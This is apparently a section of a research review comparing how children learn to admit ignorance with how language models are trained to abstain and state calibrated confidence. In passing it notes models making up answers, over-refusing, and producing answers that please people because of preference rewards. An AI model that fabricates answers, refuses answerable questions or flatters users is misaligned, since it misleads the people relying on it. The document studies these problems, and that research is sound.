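The gap between the tasks may be smaller than it looks. In the first task, Kim and colleagues counted declining to tell Max as a correct response to partial ignorance. But children declined in 53% of trials when they didn't know which toy was inside and in 37% when they did know, perhaps from shyness. Saying "Hmm" to Max also counted as correct, whereas children asked the direct question had to admit that they didn't know or were guessing.

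Other evidence suggests that children can act on uncertainty before they reliably describe it. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) had 17 children of about four and a half sort presents for two cartoon mice, blue ones for the boy and pink ones for the girl. The colours ran from blue to pink in 20 steps. A child who was unsure could pass the present to a helper, who always delivered it correctly. The children used the helper most for the colours in the middle, where they also made the most mistakes. They earned a sticker after every five presents however they had sorted them, so they weren't asking for help to win more stickers. Their judgement was rough, since they asked for help across about the middle third of the range, not only for the hardest colours.

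Children can explicitly admit ignorance at an early age. Beran and colleagues cite evidence that children as young as two and a half can indicate whether they know the meaning of a word. *Japanese and Canadian Children's Beliefs about Child and Adult Knowledge* reports that children accurately judged whether they knew simple facts, such as the name of SpongeBob SquarePants' best friend. Those who said they knew it answered "Patrick", and none of those who said they didn't know gave that name.

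In *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) challenge the age of six most directly. They suspected that children do badly because the question is artificial. The experimenter has hidden the toy and obviously knows where it is, so the child's answer helps no one.

In their version, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and went away. A second adult, who would win a sticker for naming the animal, then asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" The child sat at either a clear window, with the animal in view, or a blurry one. Another group had a solid wall in place of the blurry window, in case the blur itself was reminding children of their uncertainty. For a final group, there was no second adult, and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question.

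| Who asked, and what blocked the view | Age | Admitted ignorance when they couldn't tell which animal | Denied knowing when they could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, blurry window | 3 | 81% | 2% |
| Partner, blurry window | 5 | 61% | 6% |
| Partner, solid wall | 3 | 63% | 3% |
| Experimenter, solid wall | 3 | 45% | 5% |

The last column rules out children who just say "no" to everything. In the games with a partner, about 90% of correct admissions by three-year-olds came in reply to the first question, so the children were not merely backing down when an adult checked their answer.

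These results show that many three-year-olds can say that they don't know even when they have a possible answer to offer, but they are weaker evidence that the partner made the difference. The fall from 63% to 45% is in the expected direction and agrees with Waterman and colleagues' finding about ignorant interviewers, but it could be chance (p = 0.11 for the relevant comparison). Even the children without a partner did better than the 22% that Rohwer and colleagues observed and the 30% on Kim and colleagues' direct question.

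Something else about the game must therefore have helped. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the box, which showed the animal on only one side, made the contrast between knowing and not knowing easier to notice. The game also had three possible animals, while the earlier studies had used two toys, so a guess was less likely to be right. The warm-up before the partner games may have helped too, because it taught the children that it was fine to be unsure.

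Some of the difficulty probably isn't social. Beck and colleagues (2007), in *Can children resist making interpretations*, point out that young children also settle on one meaning of an ambiguous message, even when the task requires less language and less reflection on their own knowledge. They don't ask questions that would clear up the ambiguity.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

When police officers and social workers interview a child about suspected abuse, the child's guess can end up as evidence in court. Many interview guides therefore start with "ground rules", which tell the child how the interview differs from a conversation with a teacher. *Research on the use of ground rules in interviews with children* (Brubacher and Brown, 2026) lists three common ones: the child may say "I don't know", may say "I don't understand", and should remember that the interviewer doesn't know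 what happened.

Children usually find the rule against guessing easy to grasp. *Children's performance on ground rules questions* tested 501 children aged four to 12 with practice questions such as "What is my dog's name?", and this rule was among the easiest. According to *An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children*, most experiments find that children say "I don't know" more often after an adult encourages it.

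As with language models, saying "I don't know" more often helps children only if it replaces wrong answers and not right ones. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

In *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions* (Waterman and Blades, 2011), children aged six and eight took part in a classroom event and later answered questions about it. Instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions, without reducing correct answers to the answerable ones. In a second experiment, children first described the event in their own words. This increased correct "don't know" replies to unanswerable yes/no questions, and the younger children also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Recalling the event first may have helped them notice what they did and didn't remember.

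McWilliams and colleagues found that instructing children to say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers but also right ones. Some questions assumed something false, such as one asking for the colour of a hat nobody had worn. The best reply is "There wasn't a hat", and children who had heard the instruction gave fewer of these corrections. Adding an instruction to correct the interviewer didn't solve the problem, and having children promise aloud to say "I don't know" had no further effect. McWilliams and colleagues warn that children who feel free to say it, but can't or don't check how sure they are, may say it indiscriminately.

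The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. McWilliams and colleagues tested maltreated children, some as young as four. Their questions also contained false assumptions, so children could fail to give another kind of right answer, which was to correct the assumption.

### Practice and correction

Interviewers can also have children practise the rule, and correct them when they make mistakes. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019), 99 children, some with intellectual disabilities, attended an event about first aid and were interviewed a week later. The interviewer said it was fine to answer "I don't know" and then asked, "If I ask you what's in my pocket, what would you say?" A child who guessed got a second try, and if the child guessed again, the interviewer repeated the rule.

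| Group | Average age | Average mental age | Passed the "don't know" practice first time | Replies such as "don't know" per interview | Share of details correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability | 9.9 | 5.2 | 50% | 11.1 | 77% |
| Typical, same mental age | 5.2 | 5.4 | 64% | 14.1 | 82% |
| Mild disability | 9.7 | 6.9 | 78% | 12.0 | 86% |
| Typical, same mental age | 7.1 | 7.3 | 88% | 10.8 | 90% |
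| Typical, same age as the disabled groups | 10.3 | 11.1 | 96% | 7.4 | 91% |

Success in practice didn't predict how often a child said "I don't know" in the interview. The youngest group said it most often, although a third of these children had failed the first practice question. Brown and colleagues suspect that children can follow a rule in an exercise without recognising when it applies in a real conversation. Asking what is in a stranger's pocket is not much like asking what a child remembers from last week, and a child can easily answer it with a plausible guess such as "money".

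*How Children Signal Incomprehension* describes a more encouraging result from Henderson and Lyon (2021). Children who said they didn't understand a practice question were more likely to say so again later in the interview, whatever their age. But these children may already have been more willing to speak up.

Brown and colleagues cite a more informative study, in which Danby and colleagues compared practice with instruction alone in children aged five to nine. Practice increased spontaneous use of "I don't know" during the interview but didn't make the children more accurate. Brown and colleagues gave every child the instruction, so their own results can't show what difference the instruction made.

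At the end of the interview, Brown and colleagues asked the children 16 leading or misleading questions, and accuracy dropped from 85% to 59%. Children who gave more replies such as "I don't know" scored lower (a correlation of −0.45), while those who corrected the interviewer more often scored higher (0.60). This is probably due in part to the scoring, which divided correct answers by the number of questions. An honest "I don't know" therefore seems to have received no more credit than a wrong answer, as on most benchmarks for language models.

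Teaching people to judge their answers may work better than allowing them to withhold answers, at least with adults. In *Improving Responding to Questions*, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) showed adults a video of a burglary and trained half of them to consider how confident they were in each answer and where it came from. The trained group made fewer errors and rejected more of the unanswerable questions. A second experiment showed that the training did not work merely by alerting people that some questions had no answer. Children might need repeated training with feedback on their confidence to learn the same skill.

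### Adults as examples

Children might also learn to say "I don't know" from hearing adults say it, but none of these experiments tested this directly. In Meyer and colleagues' game, the children got a turn at asking the partner for advice, but only after the trials that counted.

The ground rule about the interviewer's ignorance comes closest to imitation, because the child hears an adult admit ignorance by saying "I don't know what happened." Waterman and colleagues' experiment with interviewers who had been absent from the event suggests that the rule should help. But the child may be responding to what the interviewer needs to find out rather than copying how the interviewer talks.

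An experiment could test whether children admit ignorance more often because they have heard an adult do so or because their interviewer does not know what happened. An adult who had seen the event would first take questions from somebody else on another subject while the child listened, and then interview the child. The adult would say "I don't know" in front of some children and answer every question in front of others. If the first group admitted ignorance more often, the adult's example would be the likely cause.

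## Feedback training in children and what it can say about models

Researchers can test the effect of feedback on children quite precisely, because they control what each child hears after each answer. Suppose a child picks the wrong picture and says they are very certain. A child given performance feedback hears only that the answer was wrong, while one given metacognitive feedback also hears that their confidence didn't fit the result. Trainers can likewise train a model on scores for correctness alone or on scores that also cover its confidence.

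The main experiments all come from the University of Bern and share an author, Claudia Roebers, so they are not independent of one another.

### From a practised task to a new one

Van Loon and Roebers (2020), in *Using feedback to improve monitoring judgment accuracy in kindergarten children*, gave 105 five- and six-year-olds picture puzzles that required reasoning by analogy. In BOLD's *Feedback helps kindergartners monitor their performance*, van Loon explains that the children matched 12 sets of pictures in each of six tasks. After each match, they said whether they thought it was right. They then heard performance feedback, metacognitive feedback or nothing. At the end of each task, they said how many reward points they deserved.

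Both kinds of feedback helped the children spot their errors, and metacognitive feedback helped more. But children who had received only performance feedback made more appropriate requests for reward points.

*Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* (Buehler, Ghetti and Roebers, 2025) reports that the children missed about two thirds of their errors even with metacognitive feedback. The training and test puzzles were also of the same kind. Buehler and colleagues wanted to know whether children would judge their answers better on a task they had never received feedback on.

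In the study, 127 Swiss children, with an average age of about seven and a half, took tests before and after six training sessions. In the tests, they studied 16 Japanese characters, each paired with a picture. After a one-minute game, they saw each character again, chose its picture from four options, and rated their confidence on a seven-point thermometer scale.

The training used different material and a different scale. In each 15-minute session, the children learned which foods 12 animals preferred. They chose each animal's food from four pictures and rated their confidence with one of four smiley faces. A recorded voice then gave feedback through headphones. In the metacognitive group, children who were wrong but very certain heard that it was "too bad", while those who were wrong and uncertain heard that their uncertainty was good. A control group instead played an attention game that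 signalled errors but involved no confidence ratings.

Buehler and colleagues measured discrimination by subtracting each child's average confidence in wrong answers from their average confidence in right ones. This gap grew from 0.61 to 0.98 points in the metacognitive group and shrank in the other two. After adjustment for group differences in age, grammar and speed at switching between rules, the metacognitive group improved 0.59 points more than the control group, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. Performance feedback had no effect compared with the control group, and neither kind of feedback improved memory.

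There are several reasons for caution:

- Buehler and colleagues had also planned a second analysis, a mixed analysis of variance, and it found no benefit. They consider the first analysis better at detecting small effects, which is reasonable, but a result that depends on the choice of analysis needs repeating.
- More than a third of the 0.59 points came from a decline in the control group.
- The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, 11 in all, so one unusual class could have influenced the result.
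- The gap can also grow because a child uses more of the scale, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The children had to choose a picture every time and couldn't withdraw an answer or ask for help. The experiment therefore shows a change in stated confidence, but not whether the children would have said "I don't know" more often.

*7- and 8-Year-Olds' Struggle With Monitoring Inaccuracy Persists Despite Feedback* (Kolloff, Roebers and Buehler, 2023) analysed training-session records from 112 children in the same project's two feedback groups. Discrimination did not improve over the six sessions in either group. If the gain on the Japanese characters is real, the children got better at judging their answers on a new task but showed no measurable improvement in judging them on the task they practised. That is possible, since each session gave only eight answers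 per child to analyse, but the mismatch makes chance a more plausible explanation for the gain.

The same records suggest that performance feedback can do harm. Children who were told only whether they were right became more confident in their wrong answers, by about 0.05 points per session on the four-point scale. With metacognitive feedback, confidence fell at first but rose again in the second half of the training. The paper's estimates suggest that overconfidence stayed roughly level in the metacognitive group and increased in the performance group, although the paper says that the metacognitive group's overconfidence fell over time.

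### Twelve sessions with younger children

*The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) doubled the number of sessions and assigned children individually. The 214 kindergarteners averaged 6.4 years old. The animal game, the Japanese characters and the change of scale were much the same as before, and the control group again played an attention game.

Neither kind of feedback gave an advantage over the control group. All three groups became slightly less overconfident, and discrimination did not change reliably in any of them. The table shows the average gap between confidence in right and wrong answers in both experiments:

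| Training | Seven-year-olds, before | After | Kindergarteners, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive feedback | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Performance feedback | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Control | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In both experiments, the gap grew after metacognitive feedback and shrank after performance feedback, so the results agree more than the headline findings suggest. The kindergarteners' results could easily be chance (p = 0.20), but they don't rule out a small benefit. During training, discrimination rose slightly with metacognitive feedback and fell with performance feedback, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

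### Why the results differ

Kolloff and colleagues suggest that the kindergarteners were too young. The seven-year-olds had already started school and had more experience of tests, mistakes and teachers' comments. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the children in van Loon and Roebers' experiment were even younger and benefited from both kinds of feedback. In *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, preschoolers who received performance feedback also predicted their results more accurately than those who received none, overestimating by an average of 0.30 compared with 0.47.

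Working memory may also matter. To learn from "it's a pity you were so certain", a child has to keep the answer, the rating and the comment in mind and apply the lesson to the next picture. Van Loon and Roebers report that only children with good working memory benefited fully from metacognitive feedback. In the BOLD article, however, van Loon says that working memory mattered less for spotting individual errors than for choosing a suitable reward. This makes working memory a weaker explanation for the kindergarteners' results, which concerned individual answers.

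The source of the feedback also differed. In van Loon and Roebers' experiment, an experimenter spoke to each child in person and could check that the child understood, which a tablet can't do. Buehler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which disagreement with an adult expert reduced overconfidence in children aged four to six. But van Loon and Roebers' experiment also used a different task and tested children on what they had practised, so any of these differences could account for its better results.

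Too little training is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two tablet experiments. The seven-year-olds received feedback on 48 answers, and the kindergarteners on about 140. Both may still be too little, since programmes that train attention and self-control often run for 20 to 30 sessions.

The difficulty of the memory test probably played a part. Before training, the kindergarteners chose the right picture 35% of the time, when guessing alone would give 25%. If they guessed whenever they didn't remember, they remembered only about 13% of the pairs, and about three in five of their right answers were lucky. The seven-year-olds got about 45% right, and by the same estimate about two in five of their right answers were lucky. A child who sensibly says "uncertain" about a lucky guess narrows the gap that the researchers hoped to widen, and in training that child would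 have been told it was a pity to be uncertain.

By the end, the trained kindergarteners were also choosing pictures about a second faster than before, while the control group hardly changed. Kolloff and colleagues suspect that the trained children had learned to get through the task efficiently instead of considering how sure they were. In *Stop and think*, Wacker and Roebers found that making children wait before answering improved their judgements in both kindergarten and second grade.

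Children may also protect themselves from bad news about their own work. This could explain why their confidence in wrong answers rose under performance feedback. It could also explain why children in another experiment found errors more easily in a classmate's answers than in their own (van Loon's *Judging own and peer performance when using feedback in elementary school*).

### The argument from children to models

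People sometimes use children as evidence about how to train a model. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Children make up answers when they don't know.
2. Interaction with other people teaches them to stop.
3. Language models resemble children in the relevant respect.
4. Therefore models need interaction if they are to stop making up answers.

The first premise is partly true. Children often answer questions they have no way to answer, but even three-year-olds can often admit ignorance when the question makes sense to them.

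The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In *Effects of Interview Preparation on Children's Acquiescence to Misleading Questions*, Saywitz, Moan-Hardie and Lamphear trained seven- and eight-year-olds before interviewing them about a classroom event. The trained children made fewer errors on misleading questions and said "I don't know" more often, but gave fewer correct answers to other questions. In an experiment described in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research projects, children aged five to eight who practised saying "don't know" and "don't understand" went along with misleading questions less than those who had only heard the instruction. Interaction can therefore help, but it risks the kind of over-refusal seen in models.

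Other things besides feedback training help children judge their own knowledge. Bayard, van Loon and colleagues, in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, tested 305 schoolchildren twice, a year apart, and found that, without any training from the researchers, they had become better at judging answers they had just given. There is also evidence for imitation. In an experiment by Lipko-Speed and colleagues, cited in the 2023 paper by Kolloff and colleagues, preschoolers became better at judging their own knowledge after watching an adult do it.

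The feedback experiments also involve some imitation. In Buehler and colleagues' training, two cartoon characters answered the first four questions of every session, expressing certainty when they were right and uncertainty when they were wrong. Both feedback groups watched them, so the demonstrations alone can't explain why only one group improved. But no group received only demonstrations or only feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback works better than imitation.

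The feedback in these experiments also doesn't closely match interactive correction. The recorded voice told children whether they were right and whether their confidence was appropriate, but not which food was correct or why they had gone wrong, so the feedback was closer to a score. If Buehler and colleagues' result carried over to models, it would support rewarding accurate confidence rather than having a teacher rewrite the model's answers.

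The third premise has some support. Both children and models can carry signs of uncertainty that don't appear in their answers, as experiments by Ferrando and colleagues and by Li and Gu showed for models. Both may therefore only need to learn to connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know". But the argument also requires that the same kind of teaching makes that connection in both, and the resemblance alone doesn't establish this.

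The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because a method can work for children without being necessary for models. Kang and colleagues' model is a direct counterexample, since it learned to abstain on unfamiliar trivia questions by imitation alone.

### The case for the comparison

Alan Turing gave the best-known defence of treating a machine as a pupil in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's mind directly. Rewards and punishments could be only part of this education, because a pupil taught with nothing else gets only the information they carry. The teacher would also need to give instructions in language. Turing accepted that the lessons would have to differ from a child's, since the machine couldn't do tasks that require legs.

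Turing's point about information is a good one, and it applies to any learner that receives a single number for a long reply, even one that doesn't closely resemble a child. Hübotter and colleagues found support for it on programming problems, where models learned more from error messages than from scores alone. Turing's point is a better reason to try interactive correction than the feedback experiments are. But the information has to be about what the model knows, and Tennby's birthday isn't information of that kind.

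Some philosophers and psychologists instead stress the social side of learning. Moll (2020) argues that children relate to other people as partners in learning, and that child and teacher both work to make it happen. This supports the claim that interaction matters for children, but it also makes that claim harder to extend to models. On this view, learning depends on a relationship between two people, and a training program that turns a comment into new parameters doesn't obviously provide one.

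### What a trainer can borrow

Research on children suggests the hypothesis that learners should receive feedback on confidence as well as correctness. Performance feedback did not improve the seven-year-olds' discrimination, much as right-or-wrong rewards left Damani and colleagues' model certain of every answer. Researchers have already tested the idea on models, with RLCR and RLMF, and those results are much stronger than anything from children. The parallel still suggests further questions, such as whether a model judges an answer better if it appears to come from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found something similar in models, though self-protection is unlikely to explain a model's behavior.

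Model trainers should not copy the feedback itself, because it favours all-or-nothing confidence. Children heard recorded approval whenever they were certain and right or uncertain and wrong. The reward in Xie and colleagues' GRPO training has the same problem, which a Brier score would avoid.

The design of the experiments is more directly useful than their results. Three precautions that the Bern researchers took have counterparts in training a model:

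| Precaution | What it guards against | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| A new task after training | Learning that applies only to the practised material | Train on people's universities, then test on chemical compounds |
| A new confidence scale | A habit of choosing certain ratings | Train with percentages, then ask for a rating from 1 to 7 |
| An active control group | Effects of practice, attention or expecting to improve | Train another copy for as long, with uninformative feedback on confidence |

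Both literatures show the need for a new task. RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets, and children's success during practice didn't predict how often they said "I don't know" when Brown and colleagues interviewed them.

For the control, a trainer could score each stated confidence against the outcome of a different, randomly chosen question. The model would score best by always stating its overall accuracy, which can improve calibration but not discrimination. Comparing this copy of the model with one trained on real feedback would show how much the real feedback taught the model about which answers to trust, beyond lowering its confidence in general.

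The experiments also show that asking children about their uncertainty can give different results from watching what they do. In *Exploration Decisions Precede and Improve Explicit Uncertainty Judgments in Preschoolers*, Lapidow, Killeen and Walker showed four- and five-year-olds objects that were hidden to different degrees. The children's choices about what to explore reflected how much was hidden before their confidence ratings did. In van Loon and Roebers' experiment, the feedback that most helped children spot errors was not the feedback that most helped them choose a fair reward. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between GPT-5-nano's stated confidence and its decisions to abstain. Someone who trains a model to state its confidence accurately should therefore test separately whether it abstains when it should.

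### What does not carry over

Children in feedback studies get far less practice than models usually do. A few dozen comments on memory for animals' food is a lot for a seven-year-old, while Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions and Shi and colleagues on about 40,000 problems. Li and Gu needed only 320 replies to a single question, but a teacher model graded every token of each reply, and the student had already learned from a vast body of text. A null result after 140 comments to a kindergartener is therefore almost no evidence about how thousands of scored replies would affect a model.

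Children and models also respond to feedback for different reasons. The recorded voice told children not to worry when they were wrong, because a discouraged child may stop listening or claim to be certain in self-defence. A score changes a model's parameters by a fixed formula, so a trainer does not need to soften it. The rewards raters give in preference training can explain why models produce answers that please people, without assuming that models want approval. Similar behaviour in children and models may therefore call for different remedies.

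Children also mature during an experiment. Van Loon (2022) notes that developmental processes affect how accurately children judge their own performance, so a study that runs for months needs a control group to separate these changes from the effect of training. A model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so if it abstains more often on the same test after training, maturation can't explain the increase.

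Children and models also store learning differently. A child who hears "it's a pity you were so certain" may be more careful on the next question and even a month later, and psychologists can't cleanly separate the immediate effect from the lasting one. In a model, the two are separate because a comment in the conversation doesn't change the parameters. The claim that interaction works for children could therefore mean that a user should correct the model during a chat or that a trainer should build corrections into its parameters, and the research on children gives no reason to prefer either.

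For these reasons, the size of an effect in children can't predict its size in models. It doesn't carry over reliably even from one group of children to another. On nearly identical tests, children given metacognitive feedback beat the control group by 0.59 points among seven-year-olds and by 0.10 among kindergarteners. Neither figure can be converted into a calibration error, an AUROC or the number of birthdays a model makes up.

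The experiments can't rank imitation, feedback and interactive correction either. That would require giving separate groups of children only demonstrations, only scores or only explanations, then giving everyone the same new test. A trainer can rank the methods for models more directly by training copies of the same model in each way, as Li, Du and colleagues did with maths problems, and testing them on facts the model doesn't know.
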